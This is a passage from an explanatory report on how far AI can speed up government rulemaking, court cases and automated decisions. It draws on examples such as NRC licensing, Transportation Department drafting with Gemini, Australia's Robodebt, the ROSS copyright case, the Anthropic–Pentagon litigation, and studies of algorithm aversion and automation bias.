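| Wait before legal effect | Statute, usually 30 days, or 60 for major rules | Congress, or the agency where an exception applies |

Faster drafting would not have shortened the legal waits for two recent rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. According to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), the agency proposed a rule for very small reactors on May 1, 2026, and took comments for 45 days, until June 15. It published a final rule for advanced reactors on March 30, and the rule took effect 30 days later.

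Officials can shorten these delays, though. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House office, promised in an October 2025 memo to review repeals within 28 days if the agency had a factual record. The limit was 14 days if the agency considered the old rule "facially unlawful", meaning plainly illegal as written. In those cases, he encouraged agencies to skip public comment under the 1946 law's "good cause" exception. The health department also dropped its policy of voluntarily inviting comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts.

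If AI made all the staff work instant, nearly all the remaining time savings would come from waivers. Suppose also that officials already agreed and the White House used all the time it had. A new requirement with a 45-day comment period would take 120 + 45 + 120 + 30 = 315 days. A repeal with a factual record would take 28 + 45 + 28 = 101 days, because the 30-day wait doesn't apply to rules that relieve a restriction. A repeal that skipped public comment would take 14 days.

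### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan for AI in lawmaking. In April 2025, its government announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). A new cabinet unit would build a database linking laws to court judgments and government services, and AI would use the database to track the effects of laws and suggest changes.

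The UAE government forecast that it would cut the time for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment by up to 70 percent, Telecom Review reported. AI could achieve a 70 percent cut without other reforms only if the tasks it speeds up now take at least 70 percent of the time. This is more plausible in the UAE than in most countries, because the cabinet drafts federal laws and the advisory Federal National Council can propose amendments but can't block a law. Drafting takes a much smaller share of the time where an elected legislature bargains over a bill for a year.

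In January 2026 the UAE government launched a white paper at Davos, written with PwC, as a road map for the system. One of its principles puts coherent and clear legislation ahead of "faster law", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi*, an account of a talk by the minister of that name, describes the system as still under development. By then the government had updated 90 percent of federal legislation, so it did most of that work before the system was ready. The system's savings have so far been forecast but not measured.

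### Selecting American rules for repeal

In July 2025 a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led, described an AI tool for choosing which federal regulations to repeal. The tool was meant to analyze about 200,000 regulations and help eliminate half of them by January 2026. In *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, Thubron reported that the projected savings were $1.5 trillion and that the tool had misinterpreted legal text.

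The GW Regulatory Studies Center published its review of the year on January 20, 2026, the anniversary of President Trump's inauguration and the target date. Several of the largest repeals it covers were still proposals, including the repeals of greenhouse gas limits for power plants and of the finding that lets the government regulate vehicle emissions. AI can list regulations to repeal in an afternoon, but an agency must still complete the legal steps for each repeal or find a lawful way to skip them.

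DOGE no longer existed by December 2025, as the title of The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025) indicates, but the method has spread. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) says the Treasury Department has reported a tool that picks out regulations for repeal and drafts the documents. The article predicts that agencies will keep using language models in rulemaking after this administration leaves office.

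### Drafting transportation rules

The Transportation Department went furthest in planning to have AI write the rules themselves. In December 2025 it held a demonstration for more than 100 employees, which ProPublica reported on the next month. The presenter said that Google's Gemini model could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. When he gave it a topic from the audience, it produced a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that the document lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people must obey.

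Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea for a rule to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write a draft, and that the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, only "good enough". By then the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called the claim marketing.

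Even if the department met the 30-day goal, the later steps could take much longer. One of its most prominent recent rules lowers fuel economy standards for cars. The department proposed it in 2025 with a target of 34.5 miles per gallon by 2031, down from the Biden administration's 50.4. It announced the final rule, with a target of 34.9, on September 28, 2026, as McKay (2026) reported in *Trump's Transportation Dept. Rolls Back Fuel Efficiency Standards Despite Surging Gas Prices*. At least about nine months passed between the proposal and the final rule. While the agency was still working on the repeal, Congress took away most of the old rule's force by reducing the maximum penalty for violations to zero.

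Still, a transportation analyst at the libertarian Reason Foundation told ProPublica that the breadth and speed of the department's rollbacks were unprecedented. Their speed is weak evidence that AI helped, since political priority and procedural shortcuts also speed up repeals.

### Reading public comments

Agencies have more experience using AI to sort comments. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese said at a July 2026 panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories, and that software now does this quickly and fairly well (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule,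 and that the Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments by topic and sentiment.

The UK government has published measured results for Consult, its tool that groups responses to public consultations by theme. In a 2025 trial, officials compared the tool's results with their own on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and the UK government reported that the two were nearly identical. Later that year, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government's best-known figure, 75,000 days of staff time saved each year, is an estimate that assumes all departments use the tool.

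These results concern working time. Consult can't finish analysing responses until the consultation closes, so it doesn't shorten the weeks in which people can respond. It could shorten the wait for a decision afterwards if ministers are ready to decide, although a large number of AI-written responses could reduce the time saved.

Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned at the July panel that officials could tell the same software to delete or ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. People outside the agency might never learn about it, since the comment period would have run its full length.

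### The claim about nuclear licensing

In June 2026 Basia Sall, chief data officer of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said that AI was shortening the agency's licensing reviews, and Graham put the saving at months. Dave (2026), a nuclear engineer at a national laboratory, reports in the slides *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* that licensing NuScale's small reactor, around 2020, took seven years and cost $500 million. A saving of three months would be less than 4 percent of a seven-year review, but 17 percent of an 18-month one.

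The NRC changed much more than its software. The 2024 ADVANCE Act directed it to speed up licensing, and in May 2025 Trump ordered it to complete reviews of new reactor designs within 18 months. Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) attributes the recent acceleration to these mandates. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (October 2025) found that the agency had cut schedules for construction permits by up to eight months by running reviews in parallel, managing them better and working differently with its expert safety committee, none of which requires AI.

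The dates of one review also suggest that other changes mattered more. In December 2025, the NRC finished its safety evaluation of a TerraPower reactor in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. The agency had launched its first generative AI tool, a chatbot that answers employees' questions from NRC documents, only that August. In FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), Sall said in March 2026 that most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots and that it was testing new models on public data. AI can't account for most of the nine months saved on this review, though it may well have saved months on some others by June.

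AI could eventually save more time by reducing the rounds of questions between the agency and applicants. Dave and his colleagues examined more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that these exchanges dominate the interaction. AI might find a missing calculation before the applicant files, so the agency doesn't have to ask for it months later. It can also help applicants prepare their applications. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* describes a test in which AI turned a safety analysis into licensing content in one day instead of several weeks. The time saved comes before the NRC's review starts, so it would not appear in the agency's review times.

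Meanwhile, the NRC has been losing reviewers. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 study by GAO, the congressional watchdog, found a net loss of about 500 staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers to hire directly and to pay more, but the agency had used neither by July 2026. In Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026), Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that many senior executives and specialists had left.

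Reviews could be taking less time and fewer people because the agency has become more efficient, because AI is doing some of the work, or because reviewers check less, and review times can't show which. The NRC is also changing what it checks. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision. In July the agency proposed replacing the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. The committee supports efficient regulation but asks whether the agency has assessed the combined effect of these changes on safety.

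President Trump's order did not keep the NRC's rulemaking on schedule. E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* reported that the order gave the NRC nine months to propose new rules and another nine to finish them. The first deadline fell in late February 2026, but the proposal for very small reactors appeared in May and the one on radiation in July.

### Acting in days without AI

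On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department didn't need AI to act this fast because Congress had already given it the power, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from public comment and from ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

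That same month, Trump had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. His executive order ruled out a licensing requirement. But OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government could now stop a model quickly, but outsiders had little way to judge whether it used that power well.

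Legislatures can also act in days when enough members agree. In April 2025, the British Parliament took a bill on control of steelworks through all its readings in both houses on one Saturday to keep two blast furnaces from closing. A bill's readings normally take place over months, but members can agree to hold them one after another.

Congress has no such agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on how strict to be:

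- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

Congress already has three texts, so drafting isn't the bottleneck. AI might help staff find a compromise or predict how a clause would work, but members would still have to accept the compromise and vote. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would then start 18 months after passage, so if Congress had passed it in early December 2026, they would begin around June 2028.

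### Whether fast rules hold up in court

The main legal objection to drafting rules with AI is that a rule needs reasons as well as text. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can strike down a rule if the agency hasn't connected its evidence to its decision. An agency may struggle to show that it reasoned at all if nobody knows how a model reached its conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel ask whether agencies that develop rules with AI can meet this standard, and warn that greater efficiency may make rulemaking less transparent. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor group, predicted at the July panel that relying too much on AI could bring more scrutiny from judges instead of more repeals.

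A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, argues that the standard procedure for buying commercial products gives agencies little power to make a vendor disclose how it trained a model. It concludes that agencies generally can't buy a model this way and still follow the Administrative Procedure Act.

That conclusion seems too strong, because judges don't normally inquire into an official's private thinking either. They examine the agency's published reasons and the evidence behind them. An official who checks every claim in an AI draft can adopt its reasoning and defend it. The model's opacity matters more when its output is itself the evidence, as with a cost estimate or a summary of thousands of comments that nobody has read. It also matters when the agency lacks staff to check the model's work, and the Transportation Department has lost more than 100 lawyers since Trump returned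 to office.

A loss in court can add more time than AI saved. Suppose AI shortens drafting by five months, and an agency that loses in court needs 25 months to replace its rule. The saving disappears if haste raises the chance of losing by 20 percentage points. Repeals that skip public comment are especially vulnerable in court, because they depend on the agency's view that the old rule is illegal. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of the law, and GW Regulatory Studies Center observes that the government now appears to win significantly fewer disputes over those readings. Clark's memo encouraged agencies to prepare a thorough economic analysis even when repealing rules they considered plainly illegal, The Regulatory Review notes, so Clark evidently expected challenges.

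The risk of reversal deters only officials who want their rules to last. Zerzan spoke of "flooding the zone", and an agency that issues many weak repeals may achieve much of what it wants if opponents can challenge only a few. Ascher (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that legal and policy experts usually do the work the department hopes to hand to AI. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to letting a high school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt.

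But people also get hurt while agencies write rules slowly. GAO found in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had taken more than seven years on average to issue a workplace safety standard. When OSHA limited silica dust, which scars the lungs, in 2016, it estimated that the rule would eventually save more than 600 lives a year. The step from formal proposal to final rule alone took two and a half years. Supporters of deregulation similarly argue that companies keep paying for useless old rules until someone repeals them.

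This reply is a good reason to speed up research, drafting and the sorting of comments, as long as people check the results. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thinks agencies should try these tools, but with a lot of skepticism. The reply is a weaker reason to drop public comment. A 45-day comment period would be less than 2 percent of the seven years OSHA needed on average, and it lets people outside the agency find errors before a rule takes effect. In the hypothetical 101-day repeal, the comment period would take up almost half the time, so officials in a hurry would have more reason to skip it.

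Decisions that need no public comment lack that protection. In 2025 DOGE employees asked ChatGPT whether individual humanities grants fell under the diversity programs that officials wanted to end, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. The public didn't learn how they had used ChatGPT until a lawsuit over the canceled grants revealed it.

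## Courts and due process

Lawsuits like the one over the canceled humanities grants are slow partly by design. Due process requires a government to follow fair procedures when it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. In a civil case, the plaintiff notifies the defendant, the defendant answers, both sides produce evidence, a judge decides and gives reasons, and the loser may appeal.

Written rules set only a small part of the time a civil case takes. A defendant in a US federal court usually has 21 days to answer a complaint. After judgment, the loser has 30 days to appeal, or 60 if the federal government is a party. The rest of the time depends mostly on how long the parties spend on evidence and motions, and on how soon a judge can deal with them.

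The government can sometimes act against a person before giving them a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, how far extra procedure would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government. On that basis, the Court let officials stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. If AI makes hearings cheaper to prepare, the government will have a weaker reason to postpone them, so AI could add procedures as well as remove them.

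### How long cases take

Federal civil cases that ended in the year to June 2026 took a median of 6.9 months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. Those that went to trial took a median of 33.7 months to get there. Only 0.4 percent of the civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025 went to trial (1,462 of 355,243), according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*. An appeal has typically added nine or ten months in recent years, so a case that went through trial and appeal at these speeds would take about three and a half years.

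In England and Wales, small claims took an average of about 50 weeks to go from claim to trial in 2024, and larger claims took about a year and a half, according to the Ministry of Justice. These are means, so they aren't directly comparable with the American medians.

The American medians can also mislead, because they cover only cases that have ended. In the year to June 2025 the median was 22.5 months, even though the courts closed about 50% more cases than the year before. The number of civil cases more than three years old fell from 261,163 to 124,112, and closing so many old cases raised the median. A court that used AI to clear its backlog could look slower for a year for the same reason.

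Courts that follow the same federal rules take very different amounts of time to bring cases to trial. In the year to September 2025, the median time to trial was 17.8 months in the district that includes Philadelphia and 51.7 months in the one that includes Manhattan. The two courts hear different mixes of cases, but a gap this large suggests that caseloads and local practice cause much of the delay, and that courts could provide due process in less time.

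### Whether the court has to rule first

In most US states, a landlord needs a court's approval before removing a tenant, so if the court takes six months, the tenant keeps the home for that time. A lawsuit against an automated system usually comes after the system is already in use, and the system keeps running until a plaintiff wins. If an agency's system wrongly sends 1,000 debt notices a week and a court takes six months to rule against it, the agency sends 26,000 more in the meantime.

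Requiring a court order does little to protect people who don't contest the lawsuit. Private debt collectors generally need a judgment before they can take money from someone's wages. But *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of defendants in debt collection suits lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit.

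### Interim orders

A judge can act within days by issuing an interim order, which usually keeps things as they are until a fuller ruling. A US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order before the other side has had a chance to respond, if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side and can last until the case ends.

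To get a preliminary injunction, an applicant must show that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors them, and that the order serves the public interest. English courts apply a similar test, asking whether there is a serious question to try, whether money could make up for the loss, and which side would suffer more from a wrong interim decision.

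The rules for injunctions work poorly for many automated decisions. Courts usually treat lost money as reparable because it can be repaid later, but a poor family may lose its home over a wrongful debt before then. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA*, federal judges also generally can't extend an injunction beyond what the people who sued need. Thousands of people can still sue together as a class, but they need a lawyer to bring the case and a judge to approve the class.

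An interim order can also last for years and then fail on appeal. In May 2022, a federal judge in New York protected the nonprofit Upsolve from the state's rules on who may give legal advice. Upsolve was training volunteers to help people answer debt collection suits. It had relied on the order for more than three years when an appeals court threw it out in September 2025 because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test.

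### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out automated debt notices for more than three years before a lawsuit ended it. Welfare payments depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took the tax office's figure for the whole year, divided it by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, averaging would credit them with A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment and produce a debt they didn't owe. People then had to disprove these debts, often with payslips from years earlier.

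Automation raised the number of reviews from around 20,000 a year to around 20,000 a week. The main dates were:

- **Late 2014:** government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law, as a royal commission later found.
- **Mid-2016:** the automated system came into general use.
- **March 2017:** Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt.
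- **February 2019:** Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court. The government dropped her debt, so the court never ruled on it.
- **Mid-2019:** Deanna Amato brought a second case.
- **November 2019:** the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and days later conceded in court that Amato's debt was unlawful.

In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. Carney's decisions had not stopped the scheme because each applied to only one person and the tribunal didn't publish them. The government also chose not to appeal them, and an appeal could have led to a ruling that bound it in every case.

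The automated system ran for about 40 months, and Masterton's challenge was before the Federal Court for only the last nine. If the court had ruled on the day the challenge was filed, the system would still have run for about 31 months. An earlier lawsuit, or officials acting on their own lawyers' advice, would have helped far more than a faster court.

### ROSS Intelligence

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the startup ROSS Intelligence in 2020. ROSS was training an AI search tool for lawyers, and its contractor had based much of the training material on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. ROSS shut down in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, before any court had ruled on whether it had done anything wrong.

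In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that ROSS's copying might be fair use, which copyright law permits. In February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes (ABA Journal). According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026), he acknowledged that the legal questions were hard, and they went to the Third Circuit before the rest of the case was over. The court heard arguments on June 11, 2026, and upheld his ruling on September 29 in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.*, 2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls that decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

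Other companies trained several generations of far larger models during those six years, and they still don't have a clear answer. ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing court opinions, so the ruling leaves open how the law treats AI that writes new text. The delay also had some value, because a court that had to give a final answer in 2023 might have adopted the view that Bibas later rejected.

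### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon moved much faster. The company refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The company received notice by email the next day, and on March 6 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

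Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) gives the date of both filings, and Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label* describes the California hearing.

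| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | March 9 | March 9 |
| Hearing | July 30 | May 19 |
| Ruling | August 27 | September 25 |
| Days from filing to ruling | 171 | 200 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

The San Francisco judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures at issue there, CBS News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court instead found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. Since the designations rested on different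 laws, both rulings could stand.

The Washington case also shows that a government can reverse the usual order of due process. The law behind the removal order normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a decision, but it lets an agency act first when there is an urgent national security need. The D.C. Circuit held that this was fair because Anthropic learned the reasons promptly and could contest them afterwards. The original order gave the department until September 2 to remove Claude, and the court ruled more than three weeks after that deadline.

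After six months of litigation, the case still had no final decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects that the court probably will.

### Three bottlenecks in legal work

Curl and colleagues argue that AI can make briefs and contracts cheap to produce without lowering the cost of settling a dispute or closing a deal. They blame three bottlenecks: rules about who may practice law, opposing parties who both gain from AI, and the speed of human judges.

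US states generally let only licensed lawyers apply the law to a particular person's circumstances. A chatbot that helps a debtor fill in a court form may therefore be illegal, and the uncertainty deters companies from offering one. States can remove this bottleneck by loosening their rules, but they can also bring it back. Arizona lifted its restrictions on who may own a law firm, and the number of providers authorized under the new rules grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah created a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can operate under relaxed rules while officials monitor the results. The number of providers there fell from 39 to 11 after the state's supreme court raised the requirements, although the regulator had received only 20 complaints.

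AI could make the courts slower by making it easier for people to respond to lawsuits. Fewer than 30 of every 100 defendants in debt collection suits respond today. If AI helped half of the others respond, the courts would have about 65 contested cases instead of 30. More people would get a real hearing, but they would probably wait longer for it.

The second bottleneck follows from competition. If winning depends on doing better work than the other side, doubling both sides' productivity may leave their chances unchanged and give the judge twice as much to read. Curl and colleagues give the example of discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search could have made this cheap, but there were also far more documents to search, and lawyers could overwhelm their opponents with them. Large US companies reported that their average spending on major lawsuits rose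 from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Inflation accounts for about a third of that rise, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't establish how much digital documents contributed.

Judges can already limit this kind of escalation. They can appoint a neutral expert in place of two rival ones, or a "special master" to supervise discovery, and Congress could make such steps mandatory. Page limits are simpler still, because they cap how much a judge has to read, however productive the lawyers become. Escalation is therefore a stronger reason to expect high costs than long delays.

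Delays caused by how fast judges can work will probably last longest. Legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold, partly through AI-written filings. The number of federal district judgeships has stayed at 677 since at least 2021. Arbel calculates that even moving all US spending on civil legal aid to the federal courts would add at most 30 percent to their capacity. Curl and colleagues think Congress might fund more capacity in other ways, for example by taxing investors who finance lawsuits.

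Adding judges seems to speed up rulings. Legal Newsline, using data from the legal analytics company Lex Machina, reported that judges in Harris County, Texas, ruled substantially faster on several kinds of motion in 2025, after new courts opened there. Other reforms may have contributed, but the result suggests that part of the delay is time spent waiting for an available judge, which more funding can shorten.

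The time judges need to decide is harder to reduce. In Anthropic's Washington case, 129 of the 200 days came after the hearing. AI could draft an opinion in minutes, but three judges would still have to decide whether they agreed with it. Curl and colleagues want people to keep making such decisions, but they acknowledge that this is a value judgment, and the delay will last only as long as lawmakers and courts share that judgment.

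### How durable court time is

Legislatures can shorten court proceedings without AI. The law behind the Pentagon's removal order requires companies to challenge the order within 60 days, in one appeals court, and bars any other review. The challenge therefore skips the trial court, which usually gathers the evidence. The Constitution still guarantees notice and some kind of hearing, but the hearing need not be long, and in urgent cases both can come after the government has acted.

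Private parties can avoid the courts by agreeing to arbitration, in which the dispute is decided by an arbitrator chosen by them or by a private organization. Courts can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds. Two companies that want a quick answer may both prefer arbitration, and AI arbitrators could make it faster still. Consumers and employees often have less choice, because they must accept an arbitration clause to get the product or job. But arbitration binds only people who have agreed to it. A developer and a builder can't use it to keep neighbors from challenging their project, and a welfare agency can't normally use it to avoid a constitutional challenge.

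Court delays are therefore least likely to last in disputes between companies that agree to a faster process. They are more likely to last when a person can insist on a constitutional right against the government, though a legislature can still shorten them considerably. Officials who want to act quickly have a reason to ask for narrower judicial review, but that would not shorten the time people need to discover that a decision was unlawful and find a lawyer. In Robodebt, that took much longer than the court case.

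## Distrust of algorithms and the right to a human decision

Someone who loses out to an automated decision may want a person to review the case without going to court. If every such case needed that review, AI would shorten decisions much less. Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applicants. A loan officer may distrust the score and ignore it, in which case the bank gains nothing until the officer's attitude changes. A refused applicant may have a legal right to a decision by a person, which takes staff time only when someone requests it. The bank may itself require an officer to approve every refusal, but managers can drop that rule, and each approval may take only a second.

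### Losing trust after a mistake

Statistical formulas usually predict better than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite an analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10 percent on average. They wanted to know why people often choose the human forecaster anyway.

In their first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted how well each applicant had done compared with classmates. Before the main task, one group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own, with $1 for each of ten forecasts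 that came within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose them over their own, even if they had also seen the model do better. Four more experiments, with 206 to 1,036 participants each, supported this conclusion, including one in which people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. An agency could therefore abandon an accurate system after a few visible errors, even though its clerks make more errors than the system does.

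This aversion to algorithms is fairly easy to overcome. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three experiments that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. An agency might get a tool into use sooner by letting officials adjust its results a little, though such small adjustments wouldn't let them correct large errors.

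### Trusting an algorithm more than a person

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency when they changed only the stated source of a piece of advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged guesses.

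The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

Weight on advice = (second guess − first guess)/(advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would move up by nine pounds if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and by six if they thought it came from people. Similar experiments on song rankings and romantic attraction gave the same result, though researchers in the field had predicted the opposite.

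The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced national security forecasters also relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did, and they were less accurate as a result. Professionals may therefore resist AI more than the public does, sometimes without good reason.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants chose the model more often than they chose a person if they hadn't seen the model make mistakes. But both teams tested simple statistical tools on tasks with little at stake. Someone might take an algorithm's advice on a stranger's weight and still object to one deciding their disability claim.

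*In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 paper, asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm as the decision-maker in a range of settings. They split about evenly. Many shifted toward the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not. Distrust on this scale could slow an institution, but it probably won't keep a person involved in every decision unless a law or a manager requires it.

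### Whether people defer to current AI

When an organization does require human approval, the reviewer may trust the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and miss problems the system didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnoses. Its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

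The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend, had no stake in the answer and were often trying to finish quickly. In the four studies that found no automation bias, experts worked on tasks that fit their jobs. Three other studies of experts doing realistic tasks found only weak signs of it. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to check explains much of the bias. If so, automation bias should be a greater concern in an office that judges its staff by the number of cases they close than in a hospital whose doctors answer for their patients.

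Having an AI system explain its recommendations doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Having people decide before they see the system's recommendation also helps, but the reviewer then has to work through the whole case, which loses much of the time AI was supposed to save.

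### Legal rights in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

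A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and here a poor score almost always led to refusal. The court didn't say how much weight a lender can give a score before the score counts as the decision.

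The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organizations have had more freedom to let software make significant decisions alone, as long as they inform the person affected and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. For most decisions, software can now act first, with human review available afterward.

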